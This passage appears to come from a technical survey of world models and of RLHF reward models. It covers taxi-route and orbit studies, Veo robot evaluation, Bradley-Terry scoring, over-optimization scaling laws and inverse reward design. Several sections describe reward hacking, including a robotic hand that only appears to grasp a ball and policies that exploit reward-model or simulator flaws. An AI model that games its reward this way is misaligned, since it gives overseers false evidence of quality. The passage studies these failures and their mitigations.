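Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network treated two routes to the same intersection alike. It should do so when the destination is also the same, because the driver's options don't depend on how she reached the intersection. The network trained on shortest paths scored only 0.10 out of 1. The researchers also tried to draw the city map implied by a network's directions. Even for a network trained on random journeys, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

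The researchers then added detours, with a 1 per cent chance at each turn of replacing the network's choice with another legal one. The share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent for the shortest-path network, and to 8 per cent when the chance was raised to 10 per cent. The training routes had roughly 40 turns, so a 1 per cent chance per turn puts a detour in about a third of journeys, and most of those journeys seem to have failed.

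The network trained on random journeys did far better. It still completed 97 per cent of its routes when half the turns were detours. But its map was incoherent too, and it scored only 0.50 on treating equivalent routes alike. It scored nearly perfectly on a separate test of whether it could tell different locations apart. So a model can handle detours without a fully coherent map. It may be enough that its training data included wrong turns and that it can distinguish the places that matter.

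In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned something like Newton's mechanics, because the force follows from the masses and the distance, but its predictions were poor. When they looked for a formula that described the predicted forces, they found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems.

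The test may be partly unfair. A light planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, so the orbits may not contain enough information to work out the force. The program that did recover Newton's law in the same test had been given the true masses. But missing information about mass cannot explain why three of the five laws leave out distance to the sun, which a network can get directly from the coordinates. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), calls the reason for the failure unclear.

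The second study's results for the board game Othello suggest one explanation. A network trained to predict moves, and then to reconstruct the board, often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had kept "enough of" the board to do what its training rewarded. Value-equivalent models similarly ignore whatever does not affect values, and both kinds of model become unreliable for questions that depend on what they left out.

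### What a general agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites this result as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, which is a broader claim than the one they proved.

They assume a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and with fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the pump house, then start the second pump", including goals that offer a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who can see only what the agent does when given various goals can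 work out the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice and see which option it pursues. For example, one could ask it to make an unreliable pump start either fewer than 30 times in 50 attempts or at least 30 times. A competent agent pursues the likelier option. By varying the threshold of 30 and noting where the agent switches, one can estimate roughly how often the pump starts.

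If an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, a probability of 0.5 can be recovered from it to within about 0.11. If it does as well on goals of up to 501 steps, the error is at most 0.03. For rare events, the error can exceed the probability itself. With 51 steps, a probability of 0.01 has an error of up to 0.02, so a fairly capable agent might contain no trace of a breakdown that happens one time in a hundred, even though such events are often the ones a city most wants to know about.

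Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not contain any model. They state that their theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or support any deeper claim about what the agent knows. The theorem covers only worlds that the agent fully observes, so it does not apply directly to a language model browsing the web, which sees only a small part of a changing world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

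The theorem is compatible with the taxi study. The shortest-path network did well on one kind of goal, undisturbed trips, but failed as soon as the trips changed. It was never general in the sense the theorem requires, and the theorem suggests that a network with a poor model would fail at some goals. Richens and colleagues therefore give people a reason to trust the model inside an agent that has succeeded at many different long tasks, but no reason to trust a model that has done only one thing well, however often.

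### Testing robots in generated video

Companies have begun to use world models to test robots, because real trials are slow and some are too dangerous to run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted Veo, a video generator, to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would see if it made given movements. The robot's policy chooses movements based on the generated images, and Veo then generates the images that would follow. After eight simulated seconds, a person watches the video and judges whether the robot completed its task, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag.

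The team compared these results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. Veo's simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately and correlated with the real rates, but were too low. The Gemini Robotics team cites WorldGym and Ctrl-World as giving useful information about both rankings and actual success rates, but on tasks similar to those in their training data.

They then changed the scenes by adding coloured cloths, soft toys and objects that the policies had never handled. Veo correctly predicted that toys would affect their best policy least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, though a correlation across so few kinds of change is weak evidence by itself. Comparing policies was hardest when the object was new, because all of them did badly. The simulation also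 made physically impossible mistakes, such as one video in which an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

If one policy does better than another in Veo, a user can therefore take that as evidence that it will also do better on a real robot, at least on short tasks like these. She cannot take a simulated success rate of 40 per cent as a prediction of the real rate. If several other policies had scored about 20 percentage points higher in real trials than in simulation, she could predict a real rate of 60 per cent for this one on similar tasks. She would need new trials for a new kind of object, because the gap might be different.

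Simulated accidents are best treated as hypotheses to check. In one of the team's simulated videos, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. In another, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. They did not report how often such warnings were right, which matters because most could be false alarms. Suppose that a policy is dangerous in 5 per cent of scenes, and that the simulation shows an accident in 60 per cent of the dangerous scenes and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Only about a quarter of the simulated accidents would then be real dangers. They would still be well worth checking, because a test with props is easy to run and could prevent an injury. A simulation without an accident would lower the probability of danger only from 5 to about 2 per cent, so the other safety tests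 would still be needed.

The rankings are also good partly because the team trained the policies on recordings of people operating real robots, so the policies had no opportunity to learn to exploit Veo's mistakes. If the team instead trained a policy inside Veo for millions of episodes, it might learn to grip in whatever way makes a missing object appear. Its simulated score would rise, and the team would need real trials to find out whether the policy had improved.

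## Scores from reward models

An agent that plans with a world model also needs a way to rank results. For canal pumps, engineers can write a formula that counts floods and stranded barges. But nobody has a formula for a good reply to a resident who asks whether to carry his carpets upstairs. To build a chatbot that answers such questions, the city's programmers can show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a network, called a reward model, to give the chosen answers higher scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the programmers then train the chatbot, the policy here, to produce answers that score highly.

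### What a score means

Most reward models use a formula for comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that an annotator (someone who compares answers for the programmers) prefers *a* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88 per cent, and a gap of 4 raises it to 98 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen))) over all comparisons. With a gap of 2, the term for a comparison is 0.13 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 otherwise.

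The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score for one question changes no prediction. A score of 7 on its own therefore gives no information about how good an answer is, since the other answers to that question might score 3 or 12. An answer about carpets that scores 7 also need not be better than an answer about insurance that scores 3, because no annotator chose between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares several reward models after shifting each one's scores so that the untrained policy's answers average zero.

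People use these scores to forecast annotators' choices, to measure the quality of answers and to train policies. A forecast should be calibrated, so that annotators choose the higher-scoring answer 88 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 2. A measurement of quality should be higher for better answers, whatever annotators think of them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A reward model that scored this trick highly would correctly forecast the annotators' choices but mismeasure the quality of the grasp. A score used for training only has to make the policy better, and whether it does can depend on the policy, the training method and how long training lasts. In Parker's terms, the reward model has to be adequate for a type of use.

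### When annotators disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, but annotators want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

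Suppose 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer that leaves it out, so that answer's fitted score is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The gap would be the same if the grant were worth 2,000 units to the poorer customers, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers, not how strongly.

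With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them by what voting theorists call the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for unlimited data in which annotators compare every pair equally often. Suppose six of ten annotators rank three answers A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But if everyone compares every pair, A wins 12 comparisons, B wins 13 and C wins 5, so B gets the highest score. The six could put A first by falsely claiming to rank the answers A, C, B. A would still win 12 comparisons, but C would win 11 and B only 7.

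This way of combining preferences is sometimes reasonable. If annotators differ only through random errors of the same kind for every answer, the scores rank answers by their average value. Giving little weight to extreme preferences can also be sensible, since people with the strongest feelings may want something dangerous. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. So people who treat a score as an expected utility are making an assumption the data may not support.

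They proposed training the network to give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when annotators seem to judge the answer by different standards. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the network which was which. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots. When the researchers instead scored each answer near the bottom of its range, that figure fell to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent. They did not train a chatbot on the scores.

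### Accurate scores and useful scores

Researchers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one.

Suppose the city's chatbot gives a good answer half the time, a mediocre one half the time and a terrible one almost never. One reward model scores these answers 1, 0.99 and 0, so it ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, wrongly putting the terrible answer above the mediocre one. Training makes an answer more common if it scores above the chatbot's current average. The good answer scores 0.5 above the average with the second model but only 0.005 above it with the accurate one, so each training step with the accurate model changes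 the chatbot very little. In the simplest form of training, raising the share of good answers from 50 to 90 per cent takes 100 times as many steps with the accurate model.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but the speed of training depends on how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the scores. They proved a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises it tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would widen the narrow gaps, but it would also widen the gaps for questions where they are already wide. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

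In their main experiment, the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They used that model to label comparisons and trained five smaller reward models on them, which correctly ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own answers. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate model by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The variance of its scores was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The true scores of a language model trained with it rose much more slowly than those of language models trained with the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the training questions, training with one of the less accurate models even worked better than training with the true scores.

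Across these reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, but six models are too few to settle these figures. An inaccurate model's advantage is also temporary, because the true score levels off sooner and may then fall. Accuracy is enough if nobody trains the policy. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, so a perfectly accurate model always picks the best answer, even if it scores only 0.01 higher than the next.

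Tests of existing reward models show a similar difference between using them to choose answers and using them in training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which most questions have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Some questions have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the benchmark checks that the gap between a reward model's scores for red and green is no larger than the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 answers on other tests.

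The benchmark was a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models. Benchmark scores identified some of the worst reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similarly good results, provided they suited the policy (the model being trained). Results dropped sharply, even for some top scorers, when programmers had built the reward model from a different starting model than the policy or trained it on different kinds of questions. Malik and colleagues therefore advise programmers to copy the method behind a top-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy, instead of downloading the reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

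### Answers selected for their scores

A reward model can also be accurate on almost every answer a chatbot gives and still make the chatbot much worse, because training changes which answers it gives. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that has three possible answers. The policy gives a good answer 49 per cent of the time, with a true quality of 0.9, and a fair answer another 49 per cent of the time, with a quality of 0.6. The other 2 per cent of the time, it gives a bad answer with a quality of 0.4, which the reward model scores highly because of an irrelevant feature.

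Suppose the reward model scores the good answer 0.62, the fair one 0.44 and the bad one 0.64. It ranks about 92 per cent of pairs of different answers drawn from this policy correctly. Training usually balances the score against the distance from the original policy. This multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/*t*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller *t* means stronger optimization.

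| Strength of optimization | Good answer | Fair answer | Bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| *t* = 0.1 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 0.84 |
| *t* = 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| *t* = 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.56 |

At first the policy improves, because training mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Once the fair answers are gone, the policy can raise its score only by giving the bad answer more often. In the limit it gives only the bad answer, and its quality is 0.4, the worst possible. Even if the bad answer had started with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reward model had therefore ranked more than 99.9 per cent of pairs correctly, full optimization would still have ended with the bad answer. A low average error on typical answers therefore does not guarantee that unlimited optimization will produce a good policy.

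The optimizer's curse is only part of the explanation. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues point out that such noise alone can't make quality fall, and they attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better among those the annotators saw, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training then produces answers far longer than any the annotators saw, and the extra length no longer helps.

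### How quality rises and falls

This rise and fall is called over-optimization, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure it carefully. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

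They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original. For best-of-*n* sampling, this divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, *R* is about 0.99 for the best of 16 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) fitted better. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, while fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught a reward model almost nothing. A larger policy started from a higher gold score but peaked at about the same distance.

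The gold model makes these curves possible, but they show only the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. If the labels came from people and a confident tone could fool them, quality might start to fall before their labels showed a decline.

Later work also found over-optimization in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization in these methods can begin before training has gone through the data once.

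Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons, *M*. In their simplified theory, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence from the original policy is at most *K*, the average gain in quality is at most

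σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given question. Moving further from the original policy therefore stops helping once *K* reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. If *p* is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million roughly doubles the distance worth travelling. The limit on quality grows more slowly still. With 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, it rises by only 37 per cent.

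Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew with √(log *M*), as predicted. The fit was very close when the labels had no noise (*R*² of 0.97 to 0.99) and slightly looser when a third of them were wrong, though for the smallest reward model a plain log *M* fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one. The theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. The proof assumes that the reward model gives each answer its expected quality given the comparisons, so that choosing by its scores never does harm on average, and this guarantee does not cover a real network that has learned to score length.

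### Penalties, ensembles and correlated proxies

The standard precaution is to subtract from the score a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at any given distance from the original policy was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only those who know roughly at what distance the gold score peaks. A distance that is safe for one method may also be wrong for another, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-*n* sampling does for a similar gain.

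Programmers can also average the scores of several reward models, or penalise disagreement between them as they do with world models. But if all the models were trained on the judgments of annotators who like long answers, they will all give a very long answer a high score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons and found several kinds of over-optimization that such ensembles did not prevent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure when several language models judged mathematical solutions. Their combined score was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

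A more recent proposal starts from how well the score tracks quality on the original policy's answers. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the two have a known positive correlation, ρ. They replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence. To calculate this for a chatbot, one divides each answer's new probability by its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages using the old probabilities. If gains are in standard deviations, then

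gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ.

The square root is an upper limit on how much of the gain could have come from the part of the score unrelated to quality. Training maximises the expression in brackets. In the example with three answers, ρ is 0.88. A policy that always gives the good answer has a χ² of about 1, so the expression is 0.49, and this positive value guarantees an improvement. A policy that always gives the bad answer has a slightly higher score, but its χ² is 49 because that answer used to be so rare. The expression falls to −2.1, so training would avoid this policy.

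For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the old and new policies reach each state and take each action there. In all the environments they tested, this led to higher true reward than the usual method, which compares only the policies' choice of actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

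The guarantee depends on knowing ρ, which someone has to estimate by judging the true quality of a sample of answers. A random sample of 100 answers from the example has a 13 per cent chance of containing no bad ones. The score would then seem to track quality perfectly, the estimate of ρ would be 1, and the penalty would vanish. The method protects people against rare bad answers only if the sample includes enough of them.

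Programmers can address the problem more directly by having annotators compare the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model on these comparisons. The bad answer is then no longer rare in the training data. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds of this kind raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. These rounds don't correct the annotators' own errors. The final reward model may also suit only the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied failures that occur when people reuse a learned reward model to train a new policy from scratch.

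### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes that an agent treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, given the situation she had in mind when she wrote it, rather than as its goal. The agent then estimates how likely each possible goal is to be the true one and avoids situations whose value depends on which goal that is.

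Suppose an engineer rewards a pump agent for keeping the water in a canal as low as possible. She wrote the reward for winter, when no barges run, but it is now summer. She would have written the same reward whether her goal was "low water" or "low water, but deep enough for barges", so the reward doesn't help the agent tell which goal she had. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the first goal and 0.3 to the second. Draining the canal further is worth 5 under the first goal and −50 under the second, so its expected value is −11.5, and the agent leaves the water where it is.

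If she had written the reward for summer, the fact that it leaves out barges would be stronger evidence that she does not care about them. Suppose she would have left them out with probability 0.9 if she did not care about them, and 0.05 if she did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she cares falls from 0.3 to about 0.02. Draining the canal is now worth about 3.7, so the agent drains it. An agent that maximised the stated reward would drain the canal in both cases.

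*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the assumptions behind the calculation. It assumes that the designer implicitly knows her true goal and picks a reward that leads to nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. It also assumes that the agent knows which rewards she could have picked and how an agent would act on each, and that it has prior probabilities for her possible goals.

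Each of these can fail. If the engineer made a mistake that causes trouble even in winter, the agent will take the mistake as a sign of what she wants. If no goal on the agent's list involves the fish in the canal, no evidence will make the agent protect them, just as Bayes' rule cannot raise a credence of zero. If the list is very long, almost any action will conflict with some goal on it, so a cautious agent may do nothing. The calculation is also much harder for a chatbot, because its programmers would need a list of possible standards for good answers and an estimate of how a chatbot trained on each would behave.

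The standard RLHF pipeline, as Razin and colleagues describe it, contains no such inference. It maximises the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. The penalty has a similar purpose, since it makes the policy rely less on scores for answers unlike the original model's, but it applies equally to a harmless change of style and to dangerous advice. Methods that lower uncertain scores come closer to the proposal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes some that penalise answers whose estimated reward is less trustworthy. These methods account for uncertainty about the size of a score, whereas the pump agent is unsure whether the engineer's reward covers barges at all.
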